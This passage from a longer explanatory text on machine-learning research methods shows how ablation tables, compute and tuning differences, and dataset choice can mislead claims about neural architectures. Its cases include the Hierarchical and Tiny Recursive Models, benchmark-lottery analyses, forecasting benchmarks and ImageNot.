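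Two parts might together add 4 points to a baseline's score. If they are redundant, each might add 3 points on its own, so removing either one from the full model lowers the score by only 1 point. The two losses sum to 2 points, half the actual gain, and a reader might conclude that both parts are dispensable, even though removing both would lose all 4 points. Adding each part separately to the baseline overstates the total instead, since the gains sum to 6. If the parts are complementary and neither helps without the other, removing either one loses all 4 points. Those losses sum to 8, twice the actual gain, while adding either part alone to the baseline gains nothing.

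A full factorial design trains every combination of parts and averages the effect of each one over the versions with and without the others. For two parts, that is

average effect of A = ½ × (removal effect of A + addition effect of A)

which gives ½ × (1 + 3) = 2 in the redundant case and ½ × (4 + 0) = 2 in the complementary case. The two effects now add up to the total gain of 4. The averages alone would make the two systems look identical, so the team also has to report the interaction:

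interaction = f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

It is −2 for the redundant parts and +4 for the complementary ones.

The same calculation works for Braid if the plain network, at 76.1, is Braid without either part. The gate then adds 1.5 points on its own and 1.1 when the second path is already present, an average of 1.3. The second path adds 0.8 on average, and the interaction is −0.4. But with one run of each version and a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.6 because it combines four scores, so the two parts could easily have independent effects.

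A full factorial design for k parts needs 2^k versions, while a removal table needs k + 1. With five parts that is 32 versions against 6, and with ten parts 1,024 against 11, before any repeats. The factorial design uses each run better, because every run helps to estimate the effect of every part. If a team with five parts runs each of the 32 combinations once, each average effect has a standard deviation of 0.35σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The same 32 runs spread over a removal table give about 0.61σ. Fractional designs save compute by running a chosen subset of the combinations, but some interactions then can't be told apart. A team can also save compute by reporting removal and addition effects side by side, which takes 12 versions for five parts. A large disagreement between the two suggests that parts interact.

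Removal tables are useful when an engineer wants to know whether deleting the gate from a finished Braid would save computing time without much loss. That decision depends on the removal effect, not on an average over versions that nobody would build. But the removal effect does not measure the gate's share of Braid's lead over older architectures.

### What else changes with the part

Two versions can differ in more than the part under test. Deleting Braid's second path also deletes its weights and computation, so the 0.6-point drop could come from having a smaller network. A team can replace the path with a plain component of the same size, but components with the same number of weights often need different amounts of compute, so the team has to choose which to match.

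The reduced version also usually keeps the full system's hyperparameters. Suppose Braid without its gate scores 77.1 at the full system's learning rate and 77.9 after its learning rate is tuned separately. The gate's measured contribution then falls from 1.1 points to 0.3. The same unequal tuning makes baselines weak, but here it occurs within a single paper, in a table that looks like a controlled experiment.

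An ablation table also covers only the parts its authors thought to list. If Braid's training code averages the weights over time, but the paper mentions this only briefly and the ablation table leaves it out, readers will attribute its effect to the gate and the second path.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, named the failure to identify the source of empirical gains as one of four bad habits in the field. They wrote that researchers too often propose many changes without proper ablations, when sometimes a single change produces all of the improvement. Readers then believe that every change is necessary, and researchers who tested too little seem to have done extra work. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that reviewers' taste for novelty encourages the practice, and they admitted to such habits themselves. They also conceded that ablation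 is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that limited compute can make it impractical.

FTFM (Grabocka, 2026) is a network that makes predictions from data tables. It keeps one summary vector for each row and each column, and updates every cell from the summaries of its own row and column instead of letting cells attend to each other. FTFM ranked first of 29 methods on BeyondArena, a benchmark of tabular data. But Grabocka notes that the competing models differ in training data, training budget, preprocessing, size and how they combine several predictions, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's lead comes from its architecture. Finding out would have required retraining the rivals under FTFM's conditions, which was "infeasible within our available computational budget". Training FTFM alone took about 2,400 GPU hours.

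Grabocka ran a partial control by training FTFM on the same artificial tables as a rival, TabICLv2, for the same number of updates. FTFM fitted them better, which supports Grabocka's point that the new design isn't too restrictive to learn such data. But the control doesn't separate the effect of the design from the effect of model size, because FTFM has 121.6 million weights and TabICLv2 has 27.6 million.

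### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

More outside groups have tested the parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) than those of most other recent architectures. Wang, Li and colleagues, most of them from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* in June 2025. They described it as inspired by the brain, where some regions work on slower timescales than others.

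HRM contains two small transformers of four layers each. In each cycle, the low-level module updates its state twice, and then the high-level module uses the result to update its own state once. One forward pass consists of two cycles. Wang and colleagues describe the high-level module as responsible for slow, abstract planning and the low-level module for rapid, detailed computation.

HRM runs all of this inside an outer loop. It produces an answer at the end of each pass, and during training the program then computes the loss and updates the weights, a technique called deep supervision. The next pass starts from the states the last one left behind, so it can refine the answer. The loop runs for at most 16 passes, and during training a learned signal can end it early.

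HRM became famous for its result on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With 27 million weights, about 1,000 training examples and no pretraining, HRM scored 40.3% (ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports this as 41%). OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Wang and colleagues wrote of a "transformative advancement toward universal computation" and credited the two-level structure, but their paper had no ablation table.

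### ARC Prize's tests

ARC Prize published its own experiments on HRM in August 2025, in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 41% on 400 public tasks and 32% on 100 hidden ones. ARC Prize called the hidden-task score impressive for such a small model. It put the 9-point drop at the high end of normal variation, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. Chance in the choice of tasks alone gives the drop a standard error of about 5 points. ARC Prize would have expected 10% or less on the hidden tasks if HRM had merely overfitted the public ones.

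The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights, and kept the rest of the system. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM without separate tuning. With a single pass and no refinement, the two scored the same. Allowing one refinement step during training raised HRM's score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.

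*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives more exact figures from the same analysis. Deep supervision raised HRM's score from 19% to 39%, while the two-level structure raised it from 35.7% to 39.0%. Since HRM and the transformer performed equally well without refinement, these results nearly complete a factorial table.

| Architecture | Single pass | Refinement loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about 19% | 35.7% |
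| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

The loop adds about 17 points to the transformer and 20 to HRM. The two levels add nothing without the loop and 3.3 points with it, for an average of less than 2. Removing one part at a time from the full system would have led to the right conclusion here, because the loop matters much more than the levels by either measure, but nobody had published such a test. Wang and colleagues described the loop, but ARC Prize called it relatively under-documented, and the public discussion was mostly about the brain-inspired levels.

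ARC Prize also found that the loop helps mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass. Anyone who tested the loop only by switching it off in a trained HRM would have badly underestimated its effect.

Training data was another part that no table had isolated. HRM trained on worked examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks, but never on the answers it was tested on. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks, the score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance comes from fitting the weights to the evaluation tasks' examples. The 10-point drop is again a removal effect, measuring what the extra tasks add to a model that already has those examples. A model trained only on the extra tasks could not run on the evaluation tasks at all, because HRM identifies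 each puzzle by a code it must have seen in training.

The comparison with the transformer favours HRM in two ways. HRM reuses its modules, so it applies 24 layers in each pass, while an ordinary transformer with as many weights applies about eight. ARC Prize notes that the extra compute may explain part of HRM's lead. The transformer also ran with HRM's settings. The 3.3 points are therefore more likely to overstate the value of the two levels than to understate it. Still, HRM kept a small lead at every loop length above one, and an architecture that gets more computation out of the same weights may be useful when memory is strictly limited.

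### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the loop and simplified almost everything else. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network, which repeatedly updates a scratch state and then uses it to revise the current answer. With 7 million weights it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. On Sudoku-Extreme, which has hard puzzles and 1,000 training examples, a version with 5 million weights solved 87.4%, against 55.0% for HRM. ARC Prize (2025) gave the work its first prize for papers and named refinement loops the central theme of the year's progress.

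*Less is More* has the ablation table that the HRM paper lacked. Most rows put back one feature of HRM.

| Change to TRM | Sudoku accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | |
| HRM's method for learning when to stop | 86.1% | 1.3 |
| Separate high-level and low-level networks | 82.4% | 5.0 |
| No running average of the weights | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Four layers, with fewer updates | 79.5% | 7.9 |
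| Self-attention | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| HRM's shorter schedule of updates | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| HRM's shortcut for computing gradients | 56.5% | 30.9 |

The drops add up to 79.0 points, although TRM leads HRM by only 32.4, so they can't be shares of the lead. The last row, a TRM with HRM's shortcut, suggests why. The shortcut passes the error signal back through only the last two module updates of each pass, while TRM normally passes it through a whole cycle. With the shortcut, TRM keeps all its other improvements but beats HRM by only 1.5 points. Without it, undoing any one of those improvements lowers the score by 1.3 to 13.7 points. This resembles the invented complementary pair, in which removing either part makes that part seem responsible for nearly everything.

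Some rows also change the model's size or compute. The shorter schedule cuts the layers applied in each supervision step from 42 to 12, so its lower score is weak evidence about whether HRM's schedule is worse at equal compute. Using separate networks doubles the weights and still lowers the score, which is better evidence against the two-network design, at least on this task. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists depth, forward passes and weights beside each score, so readers can spot these differences. The table doesn't report the spread between seeds, so a gap of 1.3 points may be noise.

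Later work has questioned whether TRM needs both a scratch state and an answer state. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that two is the right number, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites the supporting result, a fall from 87.4% to 77.6% when the model keeps more states. The paper also describes a successor, the Simple Recursive Model. Its designers suspected that the answer state helps only by giving the network access to earlier steps, so they replaced it with an extra connection that supplies earlier context to a single state.

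### One state instead of two on Sudoku

Two other groups removed HRM's hierarchy and trained what was left. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a study from MIT, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) dropped the high-level module and doubled the low-level one to eight layers, which amounts to an ordinary transformer inside HRM's outer loop. It did as well as HRM on Sudoku or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Because the single-module version used less compute, extra compute can't explain why it matched HRM. Ge and colleagues report no repeated runs, so its slight advantage deserves little weight.

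*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four networks of 25 to 28 million weights on 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. A plain eight-layer transformer that makes one pass solved at most 0.4% of them. A recurrent transformer, which applies eight layers up to 16 times to a single state, solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM. Recurrence raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points, and hierarchy added no measurable improvement.

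The recurrent transformer matches HRM only at the best of its four saved checkpoints, which solved 51.4% of the puzzles. The others solved 34.4%, 32.6% and 25.4% of the same puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang used the HRM weights that Sapient had released and trained only the rivals, so they compared their best checkpoint with a finished model. With 500 puzzles, each score also has a standard error of about 2 points. The experiment supports the claim that a single state can reach HRM's level on Sudoku, but doesn't show that it does so reliably.

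There is much less doubt that recurrence matters. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) also lists 0% on Sudoku-Extreme for a network that predicts the solution in one pass. Its conclusion that no single-pass model could solve such puzzles, whatever its capacity, goes further than the evidence. Wang and colleagues had found that deeper transformers did better on Sudoku, though still far from perfectly.

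### The two levels in language models

The case for the hierarchy is stronger outside puzzles. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) adapts HRM to language and describes the result as a particular way of sharing weights among ordinary attention blocks rather than a separate class of architecture. In *HRM-Text* (2026), HRM's developers, Wang, Liu and colleagues, trained a version with 1 billion weights on pairs of instructions and responses. This time they varied both the architecture and the training method and tested the combinations. The table gives scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and HRM's gain on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. All the models used about the same compute.

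| Training method | Transformer, MMLU | HRM, MMLU | HRM's gain, MMLU | HRM's gain, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the whole text | 40.55 | 43.68 | +3.13 | +16.04 |
| Predict only the response | 47.72 | 50.60 | +2.88 | −9.29 |
| Same, and read the instruction in both directions | 53.15 | 60.73 | +7.58 | +2.60 |

In the last row, HRM beats the transformer on all eight benchmarks. A conventional ablation would have included only that row and credited the architecture with 7.6 points on MMLU. Under the other two training methods, the gain is about 3 points. Two-way reading might help HRM more than it helps a transformer, or the difference might be noise, since the comparison has no repeated runs. The BoolQ gains are even harder to interpret. The transformer that predicted the whole text scored 39.9% there, which is worse than guessing, so it may often have failed to answer in the expected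 form.

Unlike ARC Prize, the HRM-Text team tested a control with both recurrence and equal compute. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, HRM scored 82.2%. A looped transformer, which reuses its layers but doesn't have two levels, scored 76.2%, and a deeper transformer with 3 billion weights scored 77.0%. If people who didn't design HRM find the same gaps in repeated runs, the two levels help in language models, though they don't on Sudoku.

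The same team's comparison with TRM shows how a control can depend on a choice with no right answer. TRM uses one set of weights for both levels, so at equal size it needs about twice as much compute for the same schedule. To match compute, the team could either shorten the schedule or shrink the network. With a shorter schedule and 1 billion weights, TRM trained unstably and scored 67.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 84.5% for HRM. With the same schedule as HRM and 0.6 billion weights, it trained stably and scored 78.5%. Sharing the weights therefore lowered the score by about 17 points or 6, depending on what the comparison held constant.

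### Disabling a part after training

Some of the evidence on these models comes from switching off parts of a trained network, which takes much less compute than training a new one without them. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, did this with a public TRM checkpoint on 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The standard procedure, which runs TRM on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes a vote, scored 40.00%. A single run on the original puzzle scored 29.25%, so the copies and the vote, which are not part of the network, added 10.75 points. TRM also receives a code that identifies each puzzle, and it solved no puzzles when that code was blank or random.

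TRM was right on 38.25% of tasks after the first recursion step, and further steps raised that to 40.50%. Roye-Azar and colleagues conclude that this checkpoint behaves more like a single-pass system with a little correction than like a deep reasoner. They add that recursion may still have been important for learning, as ARC Prize found for HRM's outer loop.

Likewise, the score of zero without the puzzle code shows only that this trained network depends on the code. A network trained to read a puzzle's examples directly might not need one. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had tried that design, and that it worked well on larger datasets but did clearly worse on the small ARC set.

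Rodrigues and Kang found that setting HRM's high-level state to zero at the last of the 16 passes lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 26 points, whereas doing the same to the low-level state at any single pass they tested lowered it by less than 1 point. In mazes, the low-level state held the route. Replacing it with the state from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fifth pass onward. So HRM divides its work between the two levels in a way that depends on the task, even though a network with one state solves Sudoku about as well. They suggest that the hierarchy's value may lie in making the computation easier to study.

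*Mimir* has the most dramatic result of this kind. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained an English and Danish language model with 1.78 billion weights on the HRM-Text architecture. The model normally runs three low-level updates (L) and one high-level update (H), then repeats the sequence once. They changed this schedule without retraining the model.

| Schedule | Updates | MMLU | GSM8K |
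|---|---|---|---|
| LLLH | 4 | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| LHLH | 4 | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| LLHLLH | 6 | 54.0% | 81.1% |
| LLLHLLLH (as trained) | 8 | 59.1% | 86.7% |
| LLLLLHLLLLLH | 12 | 59.3% | 84.4% |
| LLLHLLLHLLLH | 12 | 52.4% | 0.5% |

The model tolerates extra low-level updates and loses accuracy gradually with fewer. Changing the number of high-level updates from two to one or three breaks it, even when the total number of updates stays the same. How badly it fails also depends on the benchmark. With three high-level updates, the model still picks plausible letters on MMLU's multiple-choice questions but almost never produces a usable answer on GSM8K.

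This is good evidence that the high-level module has a distinct role in the trained model, but it doesn't show that a language model needs two levels or two high-level updates. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues acknowledge this, because they varied a single checkpoint that had been trained with only one schedule. To measure what the high-level module contributes, someone would have to train models from scratch with zero, one, two and three high-level updates, at equal compute and with separate tuning for each.

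## One dataset, or a favourable set of datasets

The two levels of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model added nothing measurable on Sudoku but seem to help on language benchmarks. A careful ablation shows a component's value only on the data tested, and a fair win over well-tuned rivals has the same limit. Even if Braid beats the older rival on Benchmark A over many seeds, its inventors still need a reason to expect the same result on other photographs, medical scans or text.

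### Assumptions built into an architecture

A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across an image. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions mostly hold for photographs, so a convolutional network needs fewer examples than a fully connected one, which has a separate weight for every pixel and must learn these regularities from the data.

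Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every photograph in the same fixed way. The images keep the same labels and the same information. A fully connected network does as well as before on average, because its random starting weights favour no particular arrangement of the pixels. The convolutional network loses most of its advantage, because neighbouring pixels are no longer related. The ranking may reverse even though the usual description of the dataset (its size, shape and number of classes) hasn't changed.

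A simple model shows how much this matters. Write the score of architecture a on dataset d as

score(a, d) = quality of a + easiness of d + fit of a to d + noise

Comparing two architectures on the same dataset cancels out how easy the dataset is, but not how well it fits each architecture. If each architecture's fit varies independently from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of τ, the gap between two architectures, averaged over m randomly chosen datasets, has a standard deviation of τ × √(2/m). Extra seeds and test images don't reduce this variation. The table gives the chance that the worse architecture scores higher when τ is 1 point and there is no other noise.

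| True average gap | 1 dataset | 3 datasets | 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% | 27% | 19% |
| 1 point | 24% | 11% | 4% |
| 3.5 points | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small performance gaps between architectures often disappear on a different dataset, while large ones persist. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes datasets are chosen at random, which researchers rarely do.

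### ArchitectureIQ and its reversed winners

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a quiz for language models and human researchers. Each question describes an artificial dataset and three small candidate networks with their training recipes, and asks which will get the best test score. Ren and colleagues found the right answers by training every candidate with ten seeds. They also built pairs of datasets in which the best candidate differs from one dataset to the other.

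For the paired questions, they drew two datasets of the same kind and shape and trained the same three candidates ten times on each. They kept a pair only if each dataset had a winner whose worst run beat every rival's best run, and the two winners differed. Luck with seeds can hardly explain this, because if two candidates were equally good, all ten runs of one would beat all ten runs of the other about once in 92,000 tries.

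In one pair of datasets, each token in a sequence depends only on the one before it, and the datasets differ in how predictable the next token is. In another pair, the task is to sort table rows into two classes, which depend on products of columns in one dataset and on a sum of separate curves, one per column, in the other. In each pair, the three candidate models differ only in architecture, and a different one wins on each dataset.

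Such clean reversals are rare. The first search found 52 pairs across five kinds of data. Sampling 13,169 pairs for a sixth kind, in which the label depends on whether two particular columns have opposite signs, found none. Datasets of that kind differ mostly in which two columns matter, and the candidates treat all columns alike, as the fully connected network does with shuffled pixels.

Ren and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner reversed, so we can't tell from them how often changing the data changes the winner in practice. The networks were also tiny and trained for at most 2,048 steps. Many of the pairs differ in both architecture and optimizer. Ren and colleagues give a breakdown for a smaller set of 25 pairs, and in 5 of these the candidates differ only in architecture.

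Language models often failed to notice when a change of dataset changed the winner. They answered 81 to 95% of the questions correctly when one candidate won on both datasets, but 46 to 50% when the winner changed. They switched their answer on only 6 to 23% of the pairs. Ren and colleagues suspect that human researchers also understand data less well than architectures, though their ten human participants took only the ordinary questions.

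### Three winners from six datasets

Authors usually report an average over several datasets, which helps if they didn't pick the datasets to suit their model. Suppose the three architectures from the Braid example also have scores on six more datasets.

| Architecture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.0 | 76.3 | 72.1 | 79.0 | 71.2 | 79.4 | 75.7 |
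| Older rival | 78.0 | 75.2 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| Braid | 80.1 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 75.6 |

Across all six datasets the three are nearly tied, with Braid last by a small margin. Of the 20 possible sets of three datasets, Braid has the highest average on 6, the older rival on 7 and the plain network on 7. A paper that tested only datasets 1, 4 and 6 would accurately report that Braid leads by 1.8 points.

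SuperGLUE scores are usually averaged over its eight language-understanding tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the ranking of more than 55 models for every possible subset of those tasks. Most of the models were transformer variants that Narang, Fedus and colleagues had tested in shared code. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners. The order of the top three or top five models varied even more, with almost 60 different orderings among the 70 subsets.

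Six winners out of 55 candidates is a modest number, and it partly reflects how close the models were. Narang and colleagues had found that most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. When models are nearly tied, noise can change the leader as easily as a real difference in fit can, and recalculating the averages doesn't show which one did.

In VTAB, a collection of 19 image tasks, Dehghani and colleagues found clearer signs that some models suit particular kinds of task. The tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs, satellite or medical images, and questions about a scene's structure, such as the number of objects or their distance. The best of 32 models was not the same in all three groups. The researchers compared whole rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite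 orders. The correlation between the scene-structure tasks and the full score was about 0.7, so roughly 85% of pairs kept their order. For single tasks it averaged about 0.6, and for some it was negative. The models also differed in size and pretraining data, so architecture alone doesn't explain the differences in ranking.

A benchmark can favour one kind of model even when researchers choose datasets honestly. Dehghani and colleagues note that reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks, so authors stick to them. Every widely cited paper they checked on improving pretrained language models used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve judging how two pieces of text relate to each other. A transformer can compare every word of one text with every word of the other, so this format suits it, whether or not the format is a good test of language understanding.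 Dehghani and colleagues suggest that researchers might have put more work into convolutional language models if GLUE had used other, equally reasonable tasks.

### Long Range Arena

Long Range Arena tests how well models handle long sequences. Its tasks include evaluating nested operations on lists, classifying long texts, matching related documents, recognizing an image from a sequence of its pixels, and judging whether a path connects two points in a picture. The paper also compares eleven transformer variants designed to process long inputs efficiently.

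When Dehghani and colleagues took five of these tasks one at a time, four different models came first, and the model with the best overall score won none of them. Dropping the path task put a different model first overall, and dropping the list task instead put a third model first.

The benchmark's gaps between architectures also depend on whether the models are pretrained. Under the standard procedure, which trains every model from random weights, state-space models, which carry a running summary through the sequence, beat ordinary transformers by wide margins. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, first trained the models to reconstruct parts of the benchmark's own input sequences, without labels, and then trained them on the tasks. Several architectures improved greatly, and the gaps between them became very small. An ordinary transformer matched S4, a leading state-space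 model.

The original gap was real for models trained from scratch on labels alone, where a state-space model's built-in assumptions about sequences are a large advantage. The transformer could learn much of the same structure from the inputs once a training signal revealed it. The wide margins therefore reflected how much each architecture needed such a signal more than how well it could process a long sequence. Anyone who plans to pretrain a model should expect the smaller gap.

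### Forecasting and its standard datasets

Research on long-term forecasting relies on a small, fixed set of datasets, including records of electricity use and road traffic. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes the usual contest, in which each model predicts the next 96, 192, 336 and 720 time steps and the one with the lowest average error wins. The paper warns that doing well in this contest can replace good forecasting as the goal. Many of the standard series repeat daily or weekly, so an architecture that copies regular cycles well has an advantage that it may not have on irregular data such as exchange rates.

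In a 2025 experiment, researchers measured how far the choice of datasets could change the ranking of forecasting methods. Papers in this field usually test on four datasets. By choosing which four to use, the researchers could make 46% of the methods look like the best and put 77% in the top three. Recent neural networks were more sensitive to the choice than classical statistical methods. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

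*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large public collection of time-series datasets, proposes, as a deliberately absurd example, to improve the comparison of two time series by discarding the first quarter of each. The method beat the baseline on all twenty datasets chosen for reporting, although it was plainly a bad idea on the full archive. In an archive of 85 datasets, a method that beats the baseline on only a quarter of them has 21 wins to choose from. The paper adds that an outsider can't tell whether a team chose its subset before or after seeing the results, and gives the example of a study that used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets.

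Authors also have a choice of error measure. Forecasting papers usually report the mean absolute error and the mean squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily. Suppose model X is wrong by 1 unit on each of ten days, while model Y is wrong by 0.5 on nine days and by 4 on the tenth. Y wins on mean absolute error, with 0.85 against 1.0 for X, but X wins on mean squared error, with 1.0 against about 1.8 for Y.

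Brigato and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight models on 14 datasets to test how robust the field's published progress is. They trained about 5,000 networks in their hyperparameter searches, or about 45 for each combination of model and dataset. Slight changes to the experimental setup or the error measure undermined the belief that newly published models were advancing the state of the art. They recommend standardized evaluation, reproducible hyperparameter searches and statistical tests, and advise researchers to put less effort into ever more complex models.

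The finding concerns models that already performed similarly, and it does not establish whether one of them is best for a particular kind of series. A utility company that forecasts electricity demand needs the model that performs best on data like its own, and a field-wide average may be a poor guide to which model that is.

### 401 benchmarks for satellite images

Forecasters share a few datasets and risk designing models to suit them, but researchers who build general-purpose models for satellite images have few benchmarks in common. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, examined 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for 10.6% of all the evaluations. Of the 143 papers included in a count of shared benchmarks, 50 used none of the ten most popular. The field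 isn't converging either, since the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

With so little overlap, a model can be the best in its own paper without being compared with most of its rivals. Even papers that share a benchmark don't always agree. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers scored the same model on the same benchmark, with the same measure and the same general procedure. In 47 of them, the scores differed by 5 points or more. The most striking example from image segmentation is a model called CROMA, which scored 30.1 points at outlining cashew plantations in one paper and 62.2 in another, possibly because the two teams attached different output layers to it.

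The typical difference was only 0.1 points, but a copied baseline score matches its source exactly without confirming it. Corley and colleagues want every table to mark which scores the team copied and which it produced itself.

Corley and colleagues also found that 94 of the 126 papers that describe their pretraining data used a combination that no other paper used. As with FTFM, this makes it hard to credit a gain to the architecture. They used language models to extract the information and checked parts of it by hand, so individual counts may be slightly off, but no plausible error rate would reduce the 401 benchmarks to a core set shared across papers.

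### ImageNot

The best evidence that rankings carry over to other datasets comes from image classification. ImageNet models kept largely the same order on new test photographs for the same task, but they had all been trained on the original ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a harder test. They built a dataset of the same size, made it as different from ImageNet as they could, and trained the architectures on it from scratch.

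Like ImageNet, ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, but the two share no classes. ImageNet's pictures came from the photo site Flickr, and people checked the labels. ImageNot's pictures came from a huge web crawl, and a program assigned them to classes by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, so many labels are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

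Salaudeen and Hardt selected nine well-known architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers and ConvNeXt. They knew what ranking to expect and worried that they might keep adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected, so they decided in advance which hyperparameters to tune and set the same tuning budget for every model.

Accuracy ranged from 57 to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40 to 60% on ImageNot, but the nine architectures ranked in the same order on both. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match exactly once in 362,880 tries. The relative gains matched too. The best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and a straight line fitted to all the relative accuracies had a slope of 1.01.

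This is strong evidence against the idea that a decade of work on ImageNet produced only architectures that suit ImageNet, but it is less informative about a typical claim of superiority. The nine models are milestones, and the best and worst are 28 points apart on ImageNet. If they were evenly spaced, neighbours would differ by 3.5 points, a gap that would reverse on a new dataset less than 1% of the time under the simple model above. Some neighbours are closer than that, and when Salaudeen and Hardt trained the architectures three times each on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped.

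The experiment also ranks architectures together with their training recipes. Each model started from the settings used for its ImageNet version. AlexNet's recipe has 90 epochs and a simple learning-rate schedule, while ConvNeXt's has 600 epochs, blended training images and a running average of the weights. Wightman and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 5.1 points by changing only its recipe, so part of the ranking that carried over may be due to the recipes.

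ImageNot is also more similar to ImageNet than its name suggests. It has as many training images, and they are also web pictures in which nearby pixels are related, so the assumptions built into a convolutional network suit both datasets. An earlier study, which Salaudeen and Hardt discuss, trained ImageNet architectures from scratch on smaller and older image collections. Their accuracy on those collections was still strongly correlated with their accuracy on ImageNet, but their rankings didn't fully carry over.

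### Hardt's case for rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from such results that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but model rankings do "to a surprising degree". Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. On this view, a collapse in a model's accuracy on new photographs doesn't show that the benchmark failed, because its purpose is to rank models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of when benchmark results support broader conclusions, adds that ImageNet models also rank largely the same under different measures of accuracy.

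Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to today's language models. Their benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. The models have also seen different amounts of text that resembles the test, so a worse model can win because it saw more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that existing benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they are meant to test similar skills. The rankings agree better when every model gets the same additional training on a benchmark's own kind of data before the test. As with Long Range Arena, some of the apparent dependence on the dataset came from how the models had been prepared.

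Poor tuning can have the same effect. TabZilla, a large 2023 comparison of neural networks with tree-based models on tabular data, included a search for dataset traits that predict which kind will win. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, repeated the analysis on TabZilla's 36 hardest datasets. With the original scores, the ratio of rows to columns correlated at 0.73 with the gap between the best neural network and the best tree-based model. They then tuned a simple neural network and a tree-based model over 100 trials each, choosing the settings by five-fold cross-validation, which validates on each fifth of the training set in turn. The correlation fell to −0.02, and none of the other leading traits kept a strong correlation. Much of the apparent rule about which architecture suits which data came from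 undertuned models.

### When to expect a ranking to hold

A ranking should carry over to new data when the gap is several times larger than the usual variation in fit, the new data have the structure that the architectures assume, and there is about as much training data as before. The milestones on ImageNot met all three conditions. The leading forecasting models and the transformer variants on SuperGLUE didn't meet the first, because they were already nearly tied. The ArchitectureIQ pairs violate the second by design, and shuffled pixels violate it completely.

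An architecture's built-in assumptions help most when training examples are scarce. A convolutional network may beat a vision transformer on 10,000 photographs and lose its lead on 100 million, because the transformer then has enough data to learn the assumptions built into the convolutional network. Pretraining supplies extra examples, which may be why it closed the gap between architectures on Long Range Arena.

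Braid's second path processes a low-resolution copy of the image, so it ought to help most when an object fills the frame and least when the answer depends on fine detail, such as a hairline fracture in an X-ray. The Braid team could write down that prediction, choose datasets of both kinds, and only then train the models. If the path helps on the large objects but not on the fractures, readers will learn more about where Braid will work than they would from a small average gain over a dozen similar photograph datasets.

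## One model size and one compute budget

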